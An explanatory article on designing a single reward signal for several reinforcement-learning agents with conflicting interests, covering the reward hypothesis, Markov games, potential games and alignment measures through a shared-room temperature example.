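# One reward signal for several agents when the same outcome is good for one and bad for another

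## What makes a reward the right incentive for an agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect a higher total over time. Designers try to choose the reward so that a program with a high total has also done what they wanted, much as an employer tries to write a bonus scheme that pays for useful work. When several programs or people share one environment, the same outcome can benefit one and harm another, so it is unclear what a single number sent to all of them should reward.

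### Agents, outcomes, utilities and rewards

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a piece of software. Its environment is everything it cannot change at will. In the standard model, the Markov decision process, the agent observes the current state of the environment, picks an action and receives a reward. The environment then moves to a new state, whose probability depends only on the old state and the action. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions. Its return is the sum of its rewards over the whole run, usually discounted by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, for some γ between 0 and 1. Agents in this model maximise expected return rather than the next reward, so a chess program may sacrifice its queen if the designer rewards winning. If the designer rewards capturing pieces instead, the program may learn to capture pieces and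 lose the game.

An outcome is the state of the world, or the whole course of events, that the agents' actions together bring about. Agent i's utility, u_i(o), is a number for how good outcome o is for agent i, given that agent's own interests or goals. Its reward, r_i, is the number that somebody trains or pays the agent to maximise. The two may coincide, but they don't have to. This difference rarely appears in game theory. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that Osborne and Rubinstein, in the standard graduate textbook, take each agent's preferences as given and use the payoff function only to represent them. A payoff defined this way always matches what the agent wants, whereas a designer may write a reward that doesn't.

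### The reward hypothesis

The reward hypothesis is the best-known claim that one number per step is enough to express a goal. On this view, everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* traces the hypothesis to the computer scientist Richard Sutton in 2004.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out what conditions a goal must meet for this to hold. They describe a goal as a preference ordering over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over gambles between histories. The first step is a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern. Suppose the ordering ranks every pair of gambles and contains no cycles, and mixing the same third option into both gambles does not reverse their order. Suppose also that for any history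 ranked between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good. Then a utility function exists whose expected value ranks the gambles in the same order, and it is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

Utility is assigned to whole histories, whereas reward is given at each step. The simplest way to turn utility into reward is to set each step's reward to the amount by which that step raised the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, but each one may depend on everything that has happened since the start. Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth condition. Putting the same event t in front of two histories must scale the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends only on t. They prove that an ordering meets all five conditions if and only if a reward that depends only on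 the latest observation and action can express it, through the recursion u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where t·h is the history that starts with t and continues with h.

Some goals do not meet these conditions, such as those whose parts cannot be compared or measured on a common scale. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses this limit, and *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes that a single number is the best general way to handle several objectives. Even where the hypothesis holds, it concerns one preference ordering. Two agents who order histories differently have two utility functions, and the hypothesis does not determine whose goals a single number should express when both agents receive it.

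### Who receives the reward and who bears the consequences

The word "recipient" can mean the agent that receives the reward or whoever lives with the results of its actions. A street trader who keeps her own takings fills both roles. With a delivery robot, the roles are split between the software, which receives a point per parcel, and the customer, who gets the parcel or goes without. Bowling and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. They call goals subjective when the agent that maximises reward also holds the preferences, and objective when a designer holds the preferences and sends a separate learning agent a signal that reflects them. In the second case, Bowling and colleagues define the reward in terms of the designer's observations, because the designer may observe things that the agent does not.

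In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) model the designer's preferences over outcomes as a true reward function, r*. The agent does not know r* and picks the policy that maximises an approximation of it. One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid, with a reward based on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. The agent receives the reward, but the outages affect the utility company and its customers. The paper is about the possibility that a policy scores highly on the approximation but is disastrous according to r*.

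Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, observe that textbooks often describe the user's goal as the agent's own, as though the program were acting in its own interest. This does little harm when there is one user and one program, but with several of each, it can lead readers to assume wrongly that a higher reward is good for whichever agent receives it.

What is good for an agent may not be good overall. Knoks and Slavkovik distinguish prudence, which concerns an individual's own well-being and interests, from morality, and note that the act that serves an agent best is sometimes morally bad. They therefore propose a separate reward function for the moral standard. They also distinguish a consideration that counts towards a verdict from the verdict itself. If one person in a room feels cold and another feels hot, more heat is good for the first and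 bad for the second. These facts are compatible, and neither settles whether the warmer room is better overall. Deciding that requires a rule for weighing one person's gain against the other's loss.

### Several agents: the Markov game

A Markov decision process models one learner and treats any other agents as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. Littman called this view solipsistic in his 1994 paper, *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, and proposed the Markov game as a replacement. Game theorists already had the model. Littman wrote in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* that his contribution was to introduce it to researchers in AI and machine learning and to supply an algorithm for it.

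In a Markov game, n agents act in a common environment. The next state depends on the current state s and on the joint action a = (a_1, …, a_n), the list of what everybody does. Each agent i has its own reward function r_i(s, a), so its reward depends on the others' actions as well as on its own. In the notation of *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), lightly adapted, agent i's expected return is

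J_i(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t · r_i(s_t, a_t) ],

where π contains the policies of all the agents. With one agent the model is a Markov decision process again. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has every agent's reward lie between 0 and 1, which is convenient for proofs but does not make 0.5 for one agent as good as 0.5 for another, since the zero and the unit of each utility are a matter of choice.

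Garrido-Merchán orders such models by how much freedom they allow in the rewards. The first class has a single agent, the second has several agents with a shared payoff, and the third has several agents with arbitrary payoffs. Each class is a special case of the next. A shared reward is one function that gives every agent the same value, so r_1 = r_2 = … = r_n. Individual rewards may differ between agents.

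Two agents can have opposite incentives even when a single reward function defines both. Littman's paper deals with two players whose goals are exactly opposed, so he needs only one reward function, which player A tries to maximise and player B tries to minimise. Player B's reward is therefore minus player A's. His test game is a simplified soccer on a four-by-five grid, with one point per goal. If Littman had given both players the same number to maximise, they would have been team-mates.

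Having several reward functions also changes what counts as success. How well a policy does depends on the other agents' policies, so there is generally no single best policy. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) gives this as the reason game theory uses equilibria instead of optimal policies. The most common equilibrium concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Littman's experiment illustrates what can happen when a learner ignores how its opponent adapts. He trained two policies with Q-learning, a standard single-agent method, and two with a variant that prepares for the worst the opponent can do. He then froze each policy and trained a new challenger to beat it. The Q-learning policies won none of their games against their challengers, while the cautious ones won 35 and 37.5 per cent. Littman attributed the difference largely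 to Q-learning finding policies with no randomness, since every predictable attack in this game has a perfect defence. Because the value of an action depends on what the other agents do, a test of incentives has to state how they are assumed to behave.

### One room, two preferred temperatures

Agents A and B share a room, and each controls a unit that can heat or cool it. With both units off, the room is at 20 degrees. A's action a_A and B's action a_B each lie between −4 and 4, and the temperature is

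x = 20 + a_A + a_B,

which can come out anywhere from 12 to 28. A is most comfortable at 24 degrees and B at 18, with utilities

u_A(x) = −(x − 24)² and u_B(x) = −(x − 18)².

Zero is the best possible value for either of them.

| Temperature x | Utility for A | Utility for B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | −64 | −4 |
| 18 | −36 | 0 |
| 20 | −16 | −4 |
| 22 | −4 | −16 |
| 24 | 0 | −36 |
| 26 | −4 | −64 |

A rise in temperature helps both agents up to 18 degrees and harms both above 24. Between 18 and 24, it helps A and harms B. A and B may be people who set the temperature themselves, or two programs that act for two people. If they are programs, they receive the rewards, but the people feel the temperature.

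Suppose each agent's reward is its own utility. A then heats at full power, B cools at full power, and the room stays at 20 degrees, the same temperature as if both had switched off. Neither can gain by changing its setting alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

### Three tests of a correct incentive

Much of the disagreement over whether a reward is the right one comes from people applying different tests, three of which matter here. Let r_i(a) and u_i(a) be agent i's reward and utility when the joint action is a, let z be the actions of every agent except i, and let G be the designer's goal, expressed as a number.

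| Test | A reward passes for agent i if … | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Interest test | it ranks outcomes as the agent's own utility does | for all a and a′: r_i(a) ≥ r_i(a′) exactly when u_i(a) ≥ u_i(a′) |
| Choice test | whatever the others do, it ranks the agent's own available actions as the agent's utility does | for all z, a_i and a_i′: r_i(a_i, z) ≥ r_i(a_i′, z) exactly when u_i(a_i, z) ≥ u_i(a_i′, z) |
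| Goal test | while the others keep their actions, it rises exactly when the designer's goal rises | for all z, a_i and a_i′: r_i(a_i′, z) > r_i(a_i, z) exactly when G(a_i′, z) > G(a_i, z) |

A reward that passes the interest test also passes the choice test, because the results that agent i can reach by its own action are among the outcomes that the interest test ranks. But a reward can pass the choice test and fail the interest test. Suppose A's reward is −(x − 24)² + 10·a_B. Nothing A does affects the second term, so A chooses as it would if its reward were its utility. But if A heats at 4 while B moves from 0 to 1, the room goes from 24 to 25 degrees, A's utility falls from 0 to −1, and A's reward rises from 0 to 9. The extra term doesn't matter to someone who cares only about A's behaviour, but it would badly mislead someone who takes A's reward as a measure of how A is faring.

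The tests as written compare outcomes that are certain. Where chance comes in, the same ranking of certain outcomes is too little. The reward −|x − 24| ranks temperatures just as A's utility does. Now offer A either 21 degrees for sure or a coin toss between 18 and 24. The expected reward is −3 both ways, but the expected utility is −9 for the sure thing and −18 for the toss. By the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, a reward that agrees with u_i about gambles as well has to be u_i itself, up to a positive multiplier and an added constant. (How quickly an agent learns is a separate matter, and the usual concern of reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards.)

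For the goal test, suppose a landlord wants the room at 21 degrees, so that G = −(x − 21)². If A's reward is its own utility, it passes the interest and choice tests but fails the goal test. With B's unit off, A gains by going from 1 to 2, which warms the room from 21 to 22 degrees and raises A's reward from −9 to −4, while G falls from 0 to −1. If A's reward is G instead, it passes the goal test but fails the other two, because A would have chosen differently for its own comfort. The tenant and the landlord can disagree about which reward is correct without either being mistaken. If A is a machine with no comfort of its own and its only goal is the landlord's, then u_A is G, and the choice and goal tests are the same.

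## Can one reward match agents who want opposite outcomes?

A shared reward cannot pass the interest test for two agents who disagree about even one pair of outcomes. Suppose A strictly prefers outcome o to outcome o′, and B strictly prefers o′ to o. Let R be any reward that both agents receive. R ranks the pair as A does only if R(o) > R(o′), and as B does only if R(o′) > R(o). These inequalities cannot both hold, so R misranks the pair for at least one of the agents.

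In the room that A and B share, 20 and 21 degrees are such a pair. Going from 20 to 21 raises A's utility from −16 to −9 and lowers B's from −4 to −9. A therefore needs R(21) > R(20), while B needs the reverse. If the two values are equal, R is wrong for both, since neither agent is indifferent between the two temperatures.

The proof holds whether R is a short formula or a large neural network, and whether or not it depends on the whole history or on which agent took which action. Even a game potential, which can sometimes guide each agent's own choices correctly, cannot rank such a pair of outcomes correctly for both agents. R also fails if A strictly prefers one outcome and B is indifferent. So when chance plays no part, a shared reward can rank all outcomes correctly for both agents exactly when the agents rank them in the same order, and either agent's utility can then serve as the reward.

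A and B are far from that. A prefers the warmer of two temperatures whenever their midpoint is below 24 degrees, and B does so whenever it is below 18. They disagree when the midpoint is between those values, as it is for about 59 per cent of random pairs between 12 and 28 degrees. A compromise such as R = −(x − 21)², which is the equally weighted average of the two utilities plus a constant, matches only A on some of these pairs and only B on others. For example, it ranks 21 above 20, as only A does, and 21 above 22, as only B does.

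Developers face a related difficulty when they train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compare pairs of answers to a prompt, and developers fit one scalar reward to all the comparisons. Dong and Yu (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, note that when annotators differ, their pooled judgements can form a cycle. Suppose three annotators rank three answers 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Two of them prefer answer 1 to 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1, so no reward can match even the majority on every pair. Dong and Yu add that this impossibility becomes a tradeoff because a reward model scores answers through a learned representation, which determines which answers it can tell apart. Similarly, a reward based on a thermometer that gives the same reading at 20 and 21 degrees never ranks that pair the wrong way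 round, but it also ignores a difference that matters to both agents.

### Agreement about gambles

A reward that also ranks gambles as an agent does can differ from that agent's utility only in its zero and unit. To see why, let b be the agent's best outcome and w its worst, and suppose it prefers b to w. By the conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern, every other outcome o has a probability p(o) at which the agent is indifferent between getting o for sure and a gamble that gives b with probability p(o) and w otherwise. Let v be any function whose expected value ranks gambles as the agent does. Then

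v(o) = v(w) + p(o) · [v(b) − v(w)].

The agent's preferences determine p(o). The only free choices are v(w), which sets the zero of the scale, and v(b) − v(w), which sets its unit and must be positive.

If a shared reward R matches both agents on gambles, it must equal α·u_A + β and also γ·u_B + δ, with α and γ positive. It follows that

u_A = k·u_B + c, for some k > 0.

A shared reward fits two agents exactly only if one agent's utility is a positive rescaling of the other's, plus a constant.

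Agents can rank all the certain outcomes the same way and still fail to meet this condition. Suppose that on a cold day the room can only reach temperatures between 12 and 18 degrees, so A and B both want it as warm as possible. They can choose either 15 degrees for sure or a gamble with a two-thirds chance of 18 and a one-third chance of 12. A's utility is −81 for the sure thing and −72 on average for the gamble, so A gambles. B's utilities are −9 and −12, so B takes the sure thing. A shared reward can correctly rank warmer temperatures higher for both agents, but it will misrank this gamble for at least one of them.

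### One message, different rewards

Designers have several ways of sending the same thing to everyone that seem to get round the proof. One is to write a single function that takes the agent's identity as an input:

R(x, i) = −(x − t_i)², with t_A = 24 and t_B = 18.

A function that rewards each agent for keeping the room near its own favourite temperature contains two individual rewards. Both agents can run the same code and follow the same instruction, but at 20 degrees the function gives −16 to A and −4 to B, and as the room warms to 21, A's reward rises while B's falls.

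A list of numbers works similarly. The designer broadcasts (−16, −4) at 20 degrees and (−9, −9) at 21, and each agent reads its own entry. The individual rewards in a Markov game amount to such a list. The list alone doesn't determine which temperature is better, since one entry rises and the other falls. If both agents applied the same formula to the whole list, such as adding up the entries, they would have a shared reward again and the proof would apply.

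In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so a single number can reward both players if one of them flips its sign, as in Littman's soccer game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. One neural network guided the moves of both sides. A finished game scored +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A win for White in chess was therefore worth +1 to White and −1 to Black, so the two sides maximised opposite numbers while using the same network and game result.

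Sign flipping works only if u_B = −k·u_A + c for some positive k, which means that A and B disagree about everything. This is not true of A and B in the room. If B's reward were the negative of A's utility, it would be 9 at 21 degrees, 16 at 28 and 144 at 12. B would learn to prefer 28 degrees to 21, although its own utility is −100 at 28 and only −9 at 21. The method also fails for three agents who all oppose one another, because there are only two signs and at least two of the agents would be maximising the same number.

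A thermometer on the wall is an extreme case. Everyone in the room sees the same number, and each agent can work out its own utility from it, but sharing the reading doesn't reconcile what A and B want. Opponents can share a reward if "reward" means only the number they all see. The conflict is then in the rules for converting that number into each agent's utility, and whoever writes those rules still needs to know what each agent wants.

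### Goals that no reward can express for a single agent

A reward can fail to express a goal even when there is only one agent. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step. Alice may define the task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of courses of events. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

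One of their examples is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, no matter which. The four acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. No Markov reward makes these four better than all the others, because the reward for going left from one square cannot depend on which way the robot goes from the other squares.

The reason is easier to check in a smaller example, where an agent alternates between two states and has two actions in each. Alice accepts a policy if it uses different actions in the two states. Let f_1 and f_2 be the total discounted reward from using action 1 or 2 in the first state, and g_1 and g_2 the same for the second state. The acceptable policies have returns f_1 + g_2 and f_2 + g_1, and the unacceptable ones have returns f_1 + g_1 and f_2 + g_2. The two pairs have the same sum, so if both acceptable policies have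 the highest possible return, both unacceptable ones must have it too.

Such cases also occur in randomly generated examples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. They give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a given task and finite environment, or reports that none exists.

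Adding memory to the state can solve the problem. If the state includes the robot's last move, Alice can reward the robot for repeating it. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem in the two-state example to a violation of their fifth condition, which lets an earlier event change the strength of a later preference but not reverse it. Alice's preference reverses because the action she prefers in the second state depends on the robot's action in the first.

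Another solution is to use several reward numbers at each step. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, sets a minimum for each number and accepts a policy if its expected totals reach every minimum. In the two-state example, with a discount factor of 0.9, suppose action 2 gives rewards of 1 and −1, and action 1 gives 0 for both. The totals must be at least 2 and −8, so the discounted count of action 2 must lie between 2 and 8. Always using action 1 gives a count of 0, and always using action 2 gives 10, so both policies fail. The two policies that use a different action in each state have counts of about 4.7 and 5.3, so both pass.

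Miura also works out when this is possible in general. He describes each policy by a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. One reward number with a minimum is enough exactly when no weighted average of the acceptable lists equals a weighted average of the unacceptable ones. In the two-state example, the acceptable pair and the unacceptable pair have the same midpoint, so one number is not enough. Several numbers are enough exactly when no unacceptable list is a weighted average of acceptable ones. For policies without randomness, several numbers are always enough unless an acceptable and an unacceptable policy have the same list, for example because they differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Miura's method never needs more numbers than there are unacceptable policies. Bowling and colleagues point out that preferences that need this extra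 expressive power break at least one of their conditions.

Neither of these solutions removes conflict between agents, which is a separate obstacle. Each agent's goal can be expressed perfectly by one number that depends only on the current temperature. Giving the shared reward a memory does not help, because the proof already covers rewards that depend on the whole history. Using several numbers does not help either if both agents apply the same minimums. For example, if they accept a temperature only when u_A and u_B are both at least −9, they accept only 21 degrees, although A would rather have 22 and B would rather have 20.

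Agents can also agree completely and still have no Markov reward that expresses their goal. An example is two robots that both want the pair of them to keep moving in one constant direction. The closest result to the problem of several agents in Abel and colleagues' work is a theorem about several environments. It shows that a task can have a suitable reward in each environment separately without having one that works in all of them. But the theorem still involves only one task, which Alice gives to Bob, and nobody is worse off when he performs it.

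### Measuring how far agents agree

Agents rarely agree exactly, so it is useful to measure how far a group is from agreement. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) propose a measure for situations in which several people (the principals) each delegate their decisions to a machine (their agent). In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway worth 6 and a coast road worth 2. If both choose the same road, each loses 3 on the motorway or 2 on the coast road. The best achievable average is 4, when the cars take different roads. The ideal average is 6, but that would require each car to have the motorway to itself.

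Since the zero and unit of a utility are arbitrary, Sourbut and colleagues first put all utilities on a common scale. In their experiments, they list a player's utility for every combination of actions, subtract the mean, and divide each result by the square root of the sum of the squared results. Two players have the same preferences, including over gambles, exactly when their normalised lists are identical. The alignment of an agent with its principal is 1 minus half the distance between their normalised lists. It is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones.

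For a whole group, they compare each player's normalised list with the average of all the lists, giving more weight to players whose original utilities vary more. Collective alignment is 1 minus the weighted average distance. With two players it comes to

CA = 1 − 2 · w_A · w_B · d,

where d is the distance between the two normalised lists and the weights w_A and w_B add up to 1.

How much two agents agree depends on which outcomes are possible as well as on what they prefer. If each unit in the room can either cool it by 1 degree or heat it by 2, the four combinations give 18, 21, 21 and 24 degrees. A's utilities are −36, −9, −9 and 0, which become −0.83, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.50 after normalisation. B's are the same numbers in reverse order. The distance between the two sets of normalised utilities is 1.89, the weights are equal, and collective alignment is 0.06. If the units can only cool,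 by 1 or 4 degrees, the room reaches 12, 15, 15 or 18 degrees and collective alignment rises to 0.91. It stays below 1 because A and B still disagree about gambles.

Collective alignment also depends on how strongly each agent is assumed to feel. Multiplying A's utility by ten changes none of A's preferences, but in the first version of the room it raises collective alignment from 0.06 to 0.69, because A's utility now makes up most of the group average. The measure is only as meaningful as the comparison between one agent's units of utility and another's. The alignment score for a single agent and its principal does not have this problem.

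Sourbut and colleagues prove that when collective alignment is 1, the best available average utility equals the ideal, and that the possible gap between the two shrinks as alignment rises. In the first version of the room, the best average is −9, at 21 degrees, and the ideal is 0, which would require 24 degrees for A and 18 for B at the same time. But high alignment does not guarantee that agents will reach the best available outcome. Sourbut and colleagues also construct games with a single Nash equilibrium in which alignment approaches 1 while the loss of welfare at the equilibrium approaches its maximum. Even agents who agree completely can fail to coordinate. If A and B both wanted 24 degrees, many pairs of settings would produce it, and each might heat by 4 in the belief that the other had switched off. Garrido-Merchán points out that a game with a common payoff reduces to a single decision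 process only for a central planner who picks everyone's actions.

These measures also show what a designer gains and loses by imposing a shared reward. Suppose two programs control the units for two people who have the utilities of A and B, and the possible results are again 18, 21, 21 and 24 degrees.

| Reward given to the programs | Alignment between the programs | Program A with person A | Program B with person B |
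|---|---|---|---|
| Each gets its own person's utility | 0.06 | 1 | 1 |
| Both get −(x − 21)² | 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Both get A's utility | 1 | 1 | 0.06 |

With a shared reward, the two programs no longer disagree with each other, but they can't both agree fully with the people they act for. This second disagreement has a minimum size, because the distance from A's list to the shared reward's list, plus the distance from there to B's, is at least the direct distance from A's list to B's. For any shared reward, the two programs' shortfalls from perfect alignment with their people must therefore add up to at least 0.94. Giving both programs A's utility reaches that minimum, with the entire shortfall on B's side. The compromise at 21 degrees splits the shortfall evenly, at about 0.58 each, but makes the total larger.

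## Can one signal guide each agent's choices although their interests conflict?

A shared reward can sometimes pass the choice test for every agent, even when the agents disagree about outcomes. The test only compares joint actions that differ in one agent's own action, so B's preferences are irrelevant when A is choosing. Game theorists call a function that ranks all such pairs correctly, for every agent, a potential of the game. Monderer and Shapley set out the theory in *Potential Games* (1996). (Game potentials are unrelated to the shaping potentials that designers use to add intermediate rewards.)

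### Exact, weighted and ordinal potentials

Let P be a function of the joint action, and suppose agent i switches from a_i to a_i′ while the others keep their actions z.

| Kind of potential | What must hold for every agent and every such switch |
|---|---|
| Exact | P(a_i′, z) − P(a_i, z) = u_i(a_i′, z) − u_i(a_i, z) |
| Weighted | P(a_i′, z) − P(a_i, z) = w_i · [u_i(a_i′, z) − u_i(a_i, z)], with a fixed w_i > 0 for each agent |
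| Ordinal | P(a_i′, z) > P(a_i, z) exactly when u_i(a_i′, z) > u_i(a_i, z) |

The ordinal condition is the choice test applied to all the agents with the same reward, so one signal can pass the test for everyone exactly when the game has an ordinal potential. Every exact potential is a weighted potential, and every weighted potential is ordinal. Weighted potentials are useful because the unit of a utility is arbitrary. If P is an exact potential and we restate A's utility in units a tenth the size, changes in P no longer equal changes in A's utility, but P is still a weighted potential with w_A = 1/10.

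An exact potential exists if and only if every agent's utility has the form

u_i(a) = P(a) + d_i(z),

where P is the same for everyone and d_i depends only on the other agents' actions. If utilities have this form, d_i cancels out whenever agent i alone switches, so u_i and P change by the same amount. Conversely, if P is an exact potential, u_i − P cannot change when agent i switches, so it depends only on what the others do. The term d_i may matter a great deal to agent i's welfare, but agent i can do nothing about it.

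Even agents with exactly opposite interests can have a potential. Suppose two shops compete for a fixed number of customers, and each advertisement wins one customer from the other shop. If the shops place a_A and a_B advertisements, their utilities are u_A = a_A − a_B and u_B = a_B − a_A. Each shop gains what the other loses, and with at most one advertisement each, the collective alignment measure of Sourbut and colleagues is 0. But the total number of advertisements, a_A + a_B, is an exact potential, because a shop that places one more advertisement raises both its own utility and the total by 1.

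This works because the benefit of an advertisement to one shop doesn't depend on how many the other has placed. More generally, when two agents choose numbers from a range and their utilities are smooth, an exact potential exists if and only if

∂²u_A/∂a_A∂a_B = ∂²u_B/∂a_A∂a_B.

The left side is how much a small increase in B's action changes A's gain from increasing its own action, and the right side is the same with the agents swapped. For the shops, both sides are zero.

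Traffic is another common case. In 1973, Rosenthal proved that every congestion game has an exact potential. In these games, agents choose resources such as roads, and the cost or benefit of each resource depends only on how many agents use it. Monderer and Shapley later proved that every finite game with an exact potential can be rewritten as a congestion game. Sourbut and colleagues' example with two cars is a congestion game. The motorway is worth 6 to a car that has it to itself and 3 to each car if both take it, while the coast road is worth 2 to a single car and 0 to each of two. The potential is the sum of the payoffs the cars would get on arrival if they arrived one at a time. It is 6 + 3 = 9 if both take the motorway, 6 + 2 = 8 if they split up, and 2 + 0 = 2 if both take the coast road. A driver who leaves the coast road to join the other car on the motorway gains 1, and the potential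 also rises by 1. Both cars therefore end up on the motorway with 3 each, although they would average 4 on different roads.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two agents either cooperates with the other or defects. Each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

| A's action | B's action | A's payoff | B's payoff | P |
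|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The last column, P, is an exact potential. If A switches to defecting while B cooperates, A's payoff rises from 3 to 5 and P rises from 0 to 2. If A switches while B defects, A's payoff rises from 0 to 1 and P rises from 2 to 3. The same holds for B because the game is symmetric.

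Two programs that both receive P as their reward have exactly the same incentives as if each were rewarded with its own payoff. They both defect and get payoffs of 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. P is highest when both defect, although that joint action has the lowest total payoff.

The terms that P leaves out explain why. A's payoff minus P is 3 when B cooperates and −2 when B defects, whatever A does. B's cooperation is therefore worth 5 to A, but P omits this 5 because A cannot affect it. Likewise, P omits the harm that A does to B because B cannot affect it. P also fails the interest test for both agents, since both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection but P ranks mutual defection higher. A potential only reproduces the agents' existing incentives, so a designer who wants them to cooperate has to change those incentives.

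### When no potential exists

In matching pennies, A and B each show heads or tails. A wins 1 from B if the coins match, and B wins 1 from A if they differ. Suppose both start with heads. B can switch to tails and go from −1 to +1, a gain of 2. A then gains 2 by switching to tails as well, B gains 2 by going back to heads, and A gains 2 by following. Both now show heads again.

An exact potential would have to rise by 2 at each of these four steps and still end at its starting value, which is impossible. Weighted and ordinal potentials are impossible for the same reason, since they would also have to rise at every step. Every shared signal therefore gives at least one of the two players the wrong incentive somewhere in this game.

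The corresponding sum for the prisoner's dilemma is zero. Starting from mutual cooperation, A gains 2 by defecting, B then gains 1 by defecting, A loses 1 by cooperating again, and B loses 2 by doing the same. Monderer and Shapley showed that checking loops of this kind, in which two agents each switch and then switch back, is enough to tell whether a game has an exact potential.

The loop also shows that agents who keep adjusting to one another may never settle. If a finite game has a potential and the agents take turns switching to better actions, each switch raises the potential, so the switching must eventually stop at a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. In matching pennies, however, the switching can go on for ever, and the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability.

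### The room

A and B's room has an exact potential:

P = −(20 + a_A + a_B)² + 48a_A + 36a_B.

P comes from expanding the two utilities into u_A = −x² + 48x − 576 and u_B = −x² + 36x − 324, where x is the temperature. Both contain −x². Because x = 20 + a_A + a_B, the only other part of A's utility that A controls is 48a_A, and the only other part of B's that B controls is 36a_B. Adding these three terms gives P = −x² + 48a_A + 36a_B. Subtracting P from A's utility leaves 384 + 12a_B, which depends only on B's action, and subtracting it from B's leaves 396 − 12a_A, which depends only on A's.

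Suppose both units are off and the agents then take turns to choose their best setting.

| Situation | a_A | a_B | Temperature | u_A | u_B | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both units off | 0 | 0 | 20 | −16 | −4 | −400 |
| A heats at full power | 4 | 0 | 24 | 0 | −36 | −384 |
| B then cools at full power | 4 | −4 | 20 | −16 | −4 | −352 |

A's move raises both u_A and P by 16, and B's raises both u_B and P by 32. The agents are now at the room's Nash equilibrium, where P is highest. P has risen by 48 in total, but neither agent is better off than at the start.

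If each degree of heating or cooling lowered the utility of the agent adding it by 1, A and B would still run their units at full power, and each would end up with 4 less utility than if both units were off. Without a limit on power, there would be no equilibrium. A would keep adding heat to get back to 24 degrees, B would keep adding cooling to get back to 18, and P would have no maximum.

No shared reward can rank 20 and 21 degrees as both A and B do, but P does not need to, because its value depends on who did what as well as on the temperature. If A warms the room from 20 to 21 degrees by heating at 1, P rises from −400 to −393, matching A's gain of 7. If B does so instead, P falls from −400 to −405, matching B's loss of 5. P can have different values at the same temperature because the joint actions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are different. The choice test never requires P to rank the same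 pair of joint actions in opposite ways, because a pair that differs only in A's action is a choice for A alone.

P still fails the interest test, as every shared reward for A and B must. To send P to the agents, a designer would also need to know both settings. A reward based only on a thermometer could not work, because A and B can each move the room from 20 to 21 degrees, and the reward would have to rise when A made that change and fall when B did.

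If A's utility is −|x − 24|, which ranks temperatures in the same way, P is only an ordinal potential, and following it can lead A to the wrong choice when A is unsure what B will do. Suppose B leaves its unit off two times out of three and heats by 3 degrees the rest of the time. If A heats by 4 degrees, the room is on average 1 degree away from A's favourite temperature. If A heats by 3, the average distance is 4/3 degrees, so A should choose 4. But the expected value of P is higher at 3, because P penalises the square of the distance, and heating by 4 sometimes brings the room to 27 degrees. Weighted potentials avoid this problem because the change in an agent's utility is proportional to the change in the potential in every case, and therefore also on average.

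### Games that last more than one step

In *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021) extend exact potentials to Markov games. They define a Markov potential game as one where each starting state s has a function Φ_s of all the agents' policies. When one agent alone changes its policy, Φ_s changes by the same amount as that agent's expected return from s. As in the one-step case, each agent's return is then Φ_s plus a term that depends only on the others' policies.

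A game may not be a Markov potential game even if the rewards in every state form a game with a potential. Leonardos and colleagues give an example with two states. In state 0, A receives 2 and B nothing, and in state 1, B receives 2 and A nothing. The actions don't affect these rewards, so any constant is a potential for each state. But each agent also picks 0 or 1, and the game stays in the same state if the picks match and changes state if they differ. In state 0, A therefore wants the picks to match and B wants them to differ, as in matching pennies. If A's pick is predictable, B can always move the game to state 1. Every Markov potential game has a Nash equilibrium in which no agent randomizes, and this game has none, so it isn't a Markov potential game.

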